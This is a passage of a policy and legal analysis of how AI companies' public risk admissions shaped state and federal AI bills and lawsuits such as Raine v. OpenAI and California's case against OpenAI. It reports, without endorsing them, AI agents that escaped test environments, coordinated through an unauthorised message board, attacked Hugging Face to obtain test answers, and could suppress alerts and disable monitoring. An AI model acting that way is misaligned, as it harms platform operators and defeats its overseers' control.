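Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that Monday, according to Reuters figures that Parekh (2026) repeated in *AI*, so investors did not behave as if the company had given up much. They may have expected the delay to protect it from an expensive accident or a strict law, but one morning's trading is poor evidence, and they may have been reacting to something else. Still, if safety measures tend to please shareholders, they are a less costly signal than they appear.

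Reuters also pointed out that Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait while Amodei was asking Congress to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone. He could say that Anthropic would fall too far behind if it waited longer and its rivals did not. That defense would make the length of the wait depend on competition, although the danger he describes would be the same whether or not rivals waited.

### The promise to pause that Anthropic gave up

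Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a weaker one. Under the new version, Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", a passage that Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* quotes from Axios.

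In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the change among nine complaints about Anthropic. In his view, the company had abandoned its promise to slow or stop on its own when it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

That defence has some merit, since a policy written in 2023 could not anticipate how models would develop. But Amodei's description of the race makes the new promise look very weak. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic will rarely have a large lead. Anthropic also decides what counts as "significant", so it could almost always say that the exception applied.

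In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that it wants to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then use its lead to do alignment research. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month by then, which would leave little time for the research meant to justify the race. CA23 also grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success gives it influence over policy.

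The delay announced in November counts in Anthropic's favour. Amodei did not make it conditional on having a lead or on what rivals did, so the company went further than its weakened policy appears to require. But Anthropic can cancel a voluntary delay whenever it likes, whereas breaking a published rule would at least have been embarrassing.

In Part 2, Amodei made another conditional promise. He wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is an improvement because it doesn't depend on competitors. However, a failed test or security breach could prove only that nobody has built safe AI yet, not that it is impossible. Even if Hubinger is right that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence, that wouldn't trigger the promise. A commitment to stop unless outside experts accepted the company's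 plan would be much stricter.

### Amodei's critics and his replies

David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, thinks Amodei is the wrong person to set the pace. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely and is glad that Amodei says so. But he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be reconciled, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering.

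Karpf also attacks the September essay's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. METR can publish a damning report, but it cannot fine Anthropic or stop a training run. Amodei partly met this objection in November by asking for a law that would let the government block the release, training or internal use of dangerous models. Until such a law exists, Anthropic decides what to do about anything METR finds.

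Calvin's broader list included deals for $500 billion in computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the summer's break-ins came from a configuration error and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. Amodei replied that the computing deals and similar items were ordinary business from before his call to slow down. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better, including the letter.

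Amodei then gave his own list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political support. The company had backed a California safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular. It had delayed its Mythos model, filtered biological information very aggressively, refused to sell to companies based in China, and fought with the Pentagon. He argued that these sacrifices far outweighed the items on Calvin's list.

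Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive and doesn't think any of them was a scheme. But he believes that in several cases other considerations, not always obvious to the public, had forced the decision. A decision the company had to make anyway is not a sacrifice. Amodei is right that a critic can invent a hidden motive for any good deed, but some of these decisions are harder to explain away than others. A company might delay a model because it isn't ready to sell, but refusing paying customers is harder to explain as a commercial choice.

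The deeper disagreement is about how hard it is to make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe good management and moderate caution can do it. If that is true, steps such as a six-week delay and a few more evaluators are sensible. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, more than America's lead over China allows, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. If he is right, Anthropic could be doing far too little even if it kept every promise it made in the autumn.

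Amodei argues that Anthropic should stay in the race because it improves the whole industry by example, which he calls the "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become more interested in the practice. Altman's quick promise to accept evaluators is the best evidence for this from the autumn. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also spurs its rivals to build superintelligence faster, and that this is a bad trade if the safety practices they copy are inadequate.

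The argument also leaves open how far ahead Anthropic needs to be. Calvin had criticised the company for saying that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. He then wrote in a footnote to Part 2 that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic would lose some but not all of its influence by falling behind, and it could accept a wait longer than 14 days.

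## What legislators did with the admissions

A law could let Anthropic wait longer without falling behind its rivals, because they would have to wait too. Executives have been asking for laws since 2023, and legislators have written several. The companies mostly accepted bills that required them to publish information, and opposed or tried to soften bills that could stop a release.

### California's SB 1047

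In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down completely. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Outside auditors would check each developer every year. If a violation caused serious harm, a court could fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence.

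The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill. Wiener relied more on the companies' promises than on their fears. He said he was only asking them to keep their existing commitment to test large models for catastrophic risks. This was shrewd, because a company that fears extinction can still say that a particular bill won't prevent it, but it is harder to explain why a legal duty to keep a public promise would be ruinous.

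In July Anthropic asked for changes to the bill. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe, taking the quality of their safety plans into account, rather than enforce detailed rules before anything had gone wrong. It also opposed a new state agency for frontier models. In August legislators dropped the agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, and Wiener credited Anthropic with several of the amendments. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

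OpenAI came out against the amended bill the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should make the rules for frontier models. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision, and that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so moving away would not exempt them. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed.

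Google and Meta also objected. Meta argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models, since they cannot control what people do with a model after downloading it. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies supported the bill, and so did Musk, who said it was a "tough call".

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, and could give the public a false sense of security while a smaller model caused harm. He did not adopt OpenAI's main argument, since he wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress failed to act. The companies' lobbying may still have influenced him, but his veto message does not show it.

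### The laws that passed

Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not let the state block a model. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

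Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. In a reply to critics that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says that the company had argued for a stronger version and that "we were not the limiting factor". Only the people who negotiated the bill could confirm that. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also explains why Anthropic settled for transparency. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers, while disclosure would produce the evidence for better laws. Anthropic had made a similar objection to SB 1047 at the time, so this is more than an excuse invented afterwards.

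OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they followed comparable federal or European ones. It also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, whose organisation, Encode, was co-sponsoring the bill, for his messages about it. OpenAI said the subpoena was part of its legal fight with Musk and that it wanted to know who was funding its critics. OpenAI welcomed the bill once it became law.

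The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Companies will have to report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

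Illinois passed a frontier safety bill of its own, SB 315, in 2026, again with Anthropic's support.

### Congress in 2026

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft federal law. It would preempt, or override, state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research group, thought Congress should not pass the draft as written, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

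On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a revised version of the section on frontier models, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the House of Representatives. A developer would have to publish a safety framework if, over three years, it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. It would also have to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it followed the framework. For developers with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, a licensed organisation would also judge whether their precautions were adequate.

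Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The result depends heavily on the assessor's expectations, because someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could accept a much larger chance of disaster than someone who doesn't. The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the size thresholds but does not mention lowering them. A cheap but dangerous model could therefore escape the rules, which was Newsom's complaint about SB 1047.

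The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action by 9 September.

Senators, including Ted Cruz, were meanwhile negotiating a bill of their own. In 2025 Cruz had invited Altman to condemn government approval of AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported that President Trump's opposition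 to regulation made agreement harder.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a far stricter bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and people who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

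Companies would have a real objection to the bill's wording. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most people would call that human-level AI, and a prosecutor might argue that models already on sale qualify. But better wording would not win Amodei over, because in his November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

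By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these bills. Any still pending when the new Congress meets on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits. "Morally binding" means that nobody can take a company to court for ignoring its promises.

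The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, the framework is no more binding than the promises companies made to the Biden administration, which even the best performers in Wang and colleagues' study only partly kept. The framework did add something to those promises, since Amodei says it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

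The accord let executives who had asked for regulation sign an agreement that did not regulate them. It does not appear to have killed the Senate bill, because Everett and Gold had reported the stalled talks that morning, before the ceremony. At most, senators may have known that the accord was coming and seen less need to hurry.

### The bill Anthropic wrote for itself

In the June essay, Amodei had proposed regulating AI somewhat like the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that failed to meet high safety standards. If private organisations did the testing, the government would authorise and inspect them.

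On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the terms summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

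The draft bill would have made it hard to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

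Anthropic's draft would require the regulator to convince a judge that disaster was close, whereas an aircraft maker has to satisfy its regulator before a plane carries passengers. In September, Amodei had warned of a botnet that he estimated was at least six months away, and a court could easily decide that it was not imminent.

The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all of which Anthropic had helped to pass. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but Hashim reports that Anthropic's version went further, with wording meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. His organisation had co-sponsored California's bills, so he had an interest in protecting state laws, but anyone can check his point against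 the draft's wording.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented proposals the company had been making since June. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay, which described evaluators that the government authorises and inspects "according to certain standards". The draft let evaluators certify themselves and gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them. However, Hashim thinks the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

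Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on preemption was "not precise enough".

In his November essay, Amodei went further and outlined five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Mowshowitz quotes a later passage saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wrote that complying with the law should not protect a company that fails to take reasonable care from lawsuits.

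In about six weeks, Anthropic went from a draft that overrode the main state safety laws to an essay that proposed leaving most of them in place. Public criticism probably contributed to the change. But the essay's qualifiers, "mainly" and "in most areas", allow exceptions, and it is an outline with no legal text, so the revised bill will be better evidence of what Anthropic wants.

### Political spending

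Political donations show which side a company or executive is willing to pay to support. The largest AI campaign group, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group supports a single national framework and campaigns against candidates who favour strict state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump.

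Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In his June essay, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on model testing and job losses, without naming a sum. Meta set aside about $65 million to help candidates friendly to the AI industry in state elections. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to elect Trump, but we can infer little from that money about his views on AI law.

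Spending on ordinary lobbying is smaller. Between 2023 and 2024, OpenAI's reported federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* cites a late-2025 Forbes figure of $150 million for the fight over state AI laws, counting both sides. Most of these figures predate the main part of the 2026 election campaign, so the final totals are probably much higher.

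Brockman, not OpenAI, made the donations, and one can want strict federal rules while opposing state ones. But by the time he and Altman asked for limits on superintelligence in November 2026, he had helped pay for a campaign against a legislator who tried to write some. Anthropic's gift fits its public position better, though it was small for a company of its size. The $20 million would cover about twelve hours of computing power at the rate Anthropic later agreed to pay SpaceX.

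### Objections to a text or to being regulated

| Company | General statement | Position on specific bills | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023 | SB 1047: opposed. SB 53: asked for federal or European compliance to count, then welcomed the law. RAISE: supported the softened version | Congress should regulate frontier models; differing state laws slow innovation |
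| Anthropic | Amodei asked for aviation-style regulation in June 2026 | SB 1047: sought changes, then leaned in favour. SB 53 and SB 315: supported. RAISE: called an early version too broad, then supported the final one. Federal law: wrote its own draft | Rules should fit known risks; government powers need protection against political abuse |
| xAI | Musk told senators in 2023 that AI needed a referee | SB 1047: Musk supported it | The state should regulate AI like any other risky product |
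| Google | Chief executive Sundar Pichai has called AI too important not to regulate | SB 1047: opposed | It would make California a bad place to develop AI |
| Meta | Zuckerberg told senators in 2023 that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards | SB 1047: opposed. SB 53: called it a positive step once signed | Strict liability rules would discourage open models |

A company with real objections to a bill should say what it would change, and soften its position when legislators make that change. A company that dislikes being regulated at all will raise a new objection after each change.

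Anthropic's conduct in 2024 fits the first description. It asked for specific amendments, got several of them and moved towards support. Its objections were real, but they also served its own interests, because its main request was for less enforcement before a disaster.

OpenAI objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that Congress, not the states, should regulate AI. No amendment could have met this objection, since Wiener could not turn a state bill into a federal one. If this was OpenAI's reason, it should also have opposed other state AI laws and supported strict federal ones. But five days after Kwon's letter, Reuters reported that OpenAI was supporting a California bill on labelling AI-generated content, and in 2025 Altman said that heavy-handed prior approval at the federal level would be disastrous. The preference for Congress therefore does not explain much of OpenAI's opposition to SB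 1047 by itself. Nor does OpenAI oppose all regulation, since the labelling bill would have applied to it too.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both resisted giving outsiders an effective power to stop a release. There are respectable reasons for this, since a mistaken block could cost a company billions, while a mistaken demand for a report only creates some paperwork. Yet their warnings seem to warrant such a power, because if a model might cause a catastrophe, a published description of the risk is useful only if somebody can act on it.

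Anthropic's leaked draft is especially informative because the company, not legislators, chose the wording. Fear of political abuse explains part of the draft. Amodei had asked in June for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the Trump administration had already clashed with the company over military uses of Claude. A hearing before an independent judge is a sensible response to that fear, but the fear does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves or why states should lose the power to act.

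Musk went further than the others by backing SB 1047, but in July 2026 he proposed safety calls between rivals, which would give the government a much smaller role than the bill would have.

### Bills that quote executives and bills that executives moved

Sanders has used the admissions more than anyone else in Congress. On 10 August 2026 Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, quoting their companies' promises to stop development if a model became too dangerous and telling them to "stand by your words". When he and Casar announced their ban in September, he said the leaders of the major AI companies publicly acknowledged that they did not fully understand the technology. The press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says the bill "holds these frontier labs to their words".

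Some of those statements were out of date or conditional. Sanders quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, which the company had replaced with a weaker one six months before his letter. OpenAI and Meta had promised to stop at "critical" thresholds that they defined themselves, and Sanders asserted that AI had reached one. He was most nearly right about OpenAI, which could not rule out that month that Astra had reached its critical level for cyber risk. When he announced an earlier bill to halt data centre construction, he quoted Hassabis and Amodei in favour of slowing down. Both had said they would support it if other countries slowed down too, so their statements give little support to a pause that starts in America alone.

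The admissions clearly gave Sanders good material, but there is no sign that they formed his opinion of the industry or won his bill the votes it lacked.

Evidence that an executive's words influenced a bill would be a sponsor who changed his mind because of them, or a bill whose text changed afterwards. The evidence on the bills with better prospects points to other causes. None of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors mentioned an executive's warning when they gave their reasons in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. SB 53 drew heavily on a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed after his veto.

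LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a Semafor report that the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was the main motive for the Senate bill that Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating. The Semafor report appeared on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, so the essay cannot have started the talks, though it may have helped to keep them going. On 15 September, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a separate AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By then the essay, Coxon's resignation and the summer's break-ins were all in the news, and nobody can separate their effects.

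Coxon said what several chief executives had been saying for years. Senators may have reacted to him because he gave up his job to say it, while the executives kept theirs.

The clearest effect of a company's words on a bill was to weaken it: legislators rewrote SB 1047 after Anthropic sent them a letter, and the new version was weaker. Legislators can act on specific requests from a company's lobbyists more easily than on a chief executive's fears, and the requests are also easier to trace. Such letters therefore show more about what a company thinks the law should do about its warnings than the warnings themselves do.

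## Admissions in court: chatbot injury suits and California's case against OpenAI

Courts can act on a company's admissions even when legislators don't, because a plaintiff only has to show that existing law covers the harm. By December 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of lawsuits, and in several of the most important ones the plaintiffs cited its own statements against it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a boy who died by suicide blame ChatGPT for his death. The state of California has sued the company over a cyberattack that its AI agents carried out. Neither case has reached a verdict, so the plaintiffs' accounts are still allegations.

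### How a public statement becomes evidence

Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts, mainly because the other side cannot question the speaker. A company does not need to question itself, so its opponents may use almost anything it has said as evidence against it. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows this in federal courts, and section 1220 of California's Evidence Code allows it in that state's courts. Lawyers traditionally call such statements admissions, but they include statements that concede nothing, such as a boast about safety.

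People often confuse this rule with a narrower one for statements against interest, which covers statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if he believed them. The narrower rule is closer to the economists' idea of a costly signal.

| | A party's own statement | A statement against interest |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it | The party, or someone whose words count as the party's | Anyone |
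| Must it have hurt the speaker when he made it? | No | Yes, seriously |
| Must the speaker be unavailable to testify? | No | Yes |
| Must he have known the facts himself? | No | Yes |
| Why courts allow it | The party is there to answer for its own words | People rarely harm themselves with a lie |

If a judge admits an executive's warning as a statement by an opposing party, the jury still has to decide whether the warning was against the speaker's interest, well informed and true.

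In federal court, what an employee says about his job while he still has it counts as the company's own statement. In a California court, it counts only if the company authorised him to speak for it on the subject, which judges infer more readily for a chief executive than for a researcher. Evan Hubinger's post that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence could probably be used against the company in federal court, but a plaintiff in a California court might have to call him as a witness. Jacob Coxon wrote his post as a former employee, so it would not count as Anthropic's statement in either court.

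Altman's June 2015 remark about the end of the world has a similar problem, because he made it before OpenAI existed and so was not speaking for the company. Plaintiffs can more easily use the remark against Altman if he is a defendant. The Raines have sued him personally, and the Florida Attorney General's Office, which sued OpenAI in June 2026, also wants to hold him personally liable. Florida's lawyers stated that they knew of the defendants' public statements first-hand and alleged everything else "upon information and belief". Most plaintiffs start in that position because they have not yet seen internal documents.

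Even an admission that reaches the jury is not conclusive. OpenAI can still argue that the speaker was mistaken or that the plaintiff has taken him out of context.

### What an admission can help to prove

Someone who sues a company for negligence must show that the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable company in its position would have expected this kind of harm. The company need not have foreseen the particular victim or the exact course of events. A statement showing that the company already knew about the problem makes foreseeability much easier to prove.

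Knowledge also matters in a failure-to-warn claim. Under California law, a manufacturer can be liable for not warning of a danger that it knew about, or that the best scientific knowledge of the time would have revealed. An admission made before the injury shows that the company knew of the danger, but the company may argue that the admission was also the warning. That argument would fail if the admission appeared only in a technical report that ordinary users never saw.

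Punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, are harder to win. In California a plaintiff can get them by showing that the defendant knew its conduct would probably cause harm and deliberately failed to prevent it. The evidence must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must also show that an officer, director or manager with real power over its policies acted this way or approved the conduct.

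The Ford Pinto case shows what kind of evidence can support punitive damages. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a boy burned when the Pinto he was riding in was hit from behind. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and senior managers went ahead with the car even though they knew of inexpensive fixes. An interview in which Ford's president said that cars could be dangerous would not have shown that managers knew about this defect and how to fix it.

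### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. His parents, Maria and Matt Raine, sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability (which does not require proof of carelessness), according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. According to DW, they claimed that OpenAI had released the model Adam used despite internal safety warnings because it wanted to get ahead of Google.

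OpenAI published a blog post about its safeguards the same day. It also told reporters that the safeguards worked best in short exchanges and "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* quotes the statement.

This admission is precise because it names a safeguard and the conditions in which it weakens. It also fits how Adam used ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that he mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content.

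But OpenAI made the statement four months after Adam died. It is good evidence that the weakness existed but poorer evidence of when OpenAI found out, because the company wrote only that it had learned this "over time". If its staff knew in 2024, the parents can argue that OpenAI failed to warn users about a known danger. If they found out after Adam's death, the admission does little to prove that the company knew beforehand. The parents' lawyers can demand dated internal test results, which could show when OpenAI found out.

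The parents' *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, describes a decline that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" and alleges that the company weakened its safeguards on purpose. It claims that two months before Adam's death, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and removed suicide and self-harm from a list of prohibited content (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says*, 2025). A one-page *News Alert* (2025) about the new complaint said that OpenAI had removed safeguards twice, "both times to increase user engagement".

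Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time that this changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. A safeguard that weakens by accident suggests carelessness at most, unless managers knew and did nothing. A program that flags 377 messages also does not show that any senior manager knew about them. A written policy helps the parents more, because somebody with authority must have approved it, and it too is OpenAI's own statement.

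But the new wording does not prove the motive, because OpenAI might have decided that refusing to discuss suicide would leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to. Dupré's *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen’s Death* reports that the family's lawyers say they expect to prove OpenAI acted "with full knowledge" that its decisions would lead to deaths, which goes far beyond anything the company has conceded in public.

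In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It pointed to risk factors in Adam's life before he used the product, and to terms of use that required parental consent for minors and barred users from bypassing its protections. It attributed the harm partly to misuse and "unforeseeable use". It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

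Long conversations are an ordinary way to use a chatbot, so OpenAI's August statement makes "unforeseeable" harder to defend, at least if the company already knew about the weakness. Lawyers on both sides can also use the statement to test the claim about seeking help, by counting ChatGPT's referrals. If the safeguards were weakening, the referrals should have become rarer as each conversation went on. An even spread would suggest that length was not the problem, and the parents would have to rely more on the change in policy.

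In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated *Raine* and eleven other suits against OpenAI, according to the order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs are applying ordinary product liability theories to a new technology, as the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains. By 1 December there were 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some concern delusions or other psychological harm. In November, whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible was still an open question, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

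### The Hugging Face attack and California's claims

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. The suit centres on the attack on Hugging Face that July. According to the state's account in Arntz (2026), *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*, about 1,200 experimental agents used a shared service as an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them then attacked the platform. They took about 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days, and Hugging Face's security team worked full-time for two weeks to repair the damage. Hugging Face said that the agents seemed to be seeking the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

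Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state can sue a business for unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices. It has to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The state also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that a whole community shares. The right at issue is the safe use of internet-connected computers. Bonta wants civil penalties, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders requiring safer testing, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

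Knowledge can matter in a nuisance case too. In 2017 a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted it for home use knowing it was hazardous. OpenAI's case is different because the company ran the tests itself, so the court might require less proof of what it knew. The California Attorney General's Office still alleges, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous", and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The office supports these claims largely with OpenAI's own statements.

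| OpenAI's statement, as the state describes it | What it could help to prove | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade | The attack was foreseeable | Knowing of a general risk is different from expecting this escape |
| Assurances of strict control, constant oversight and secure test environments | OpenAI misled the public | It depends on the exact wording and which tests it covered |
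| A commitment to continuous monitoring in its Preparedness Framework | OpenAI broke its own policy | Checking records afterwards may count as monitoring |
| It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | Its monitoring failed | It did not knowingly let the attack continue |
| It lost control of agents over 80 times during testing | The attack was part of a pattern | The incidents may differ greatly in severity |
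| An October report that agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | The danger continues | OpenAI found and published the fault |
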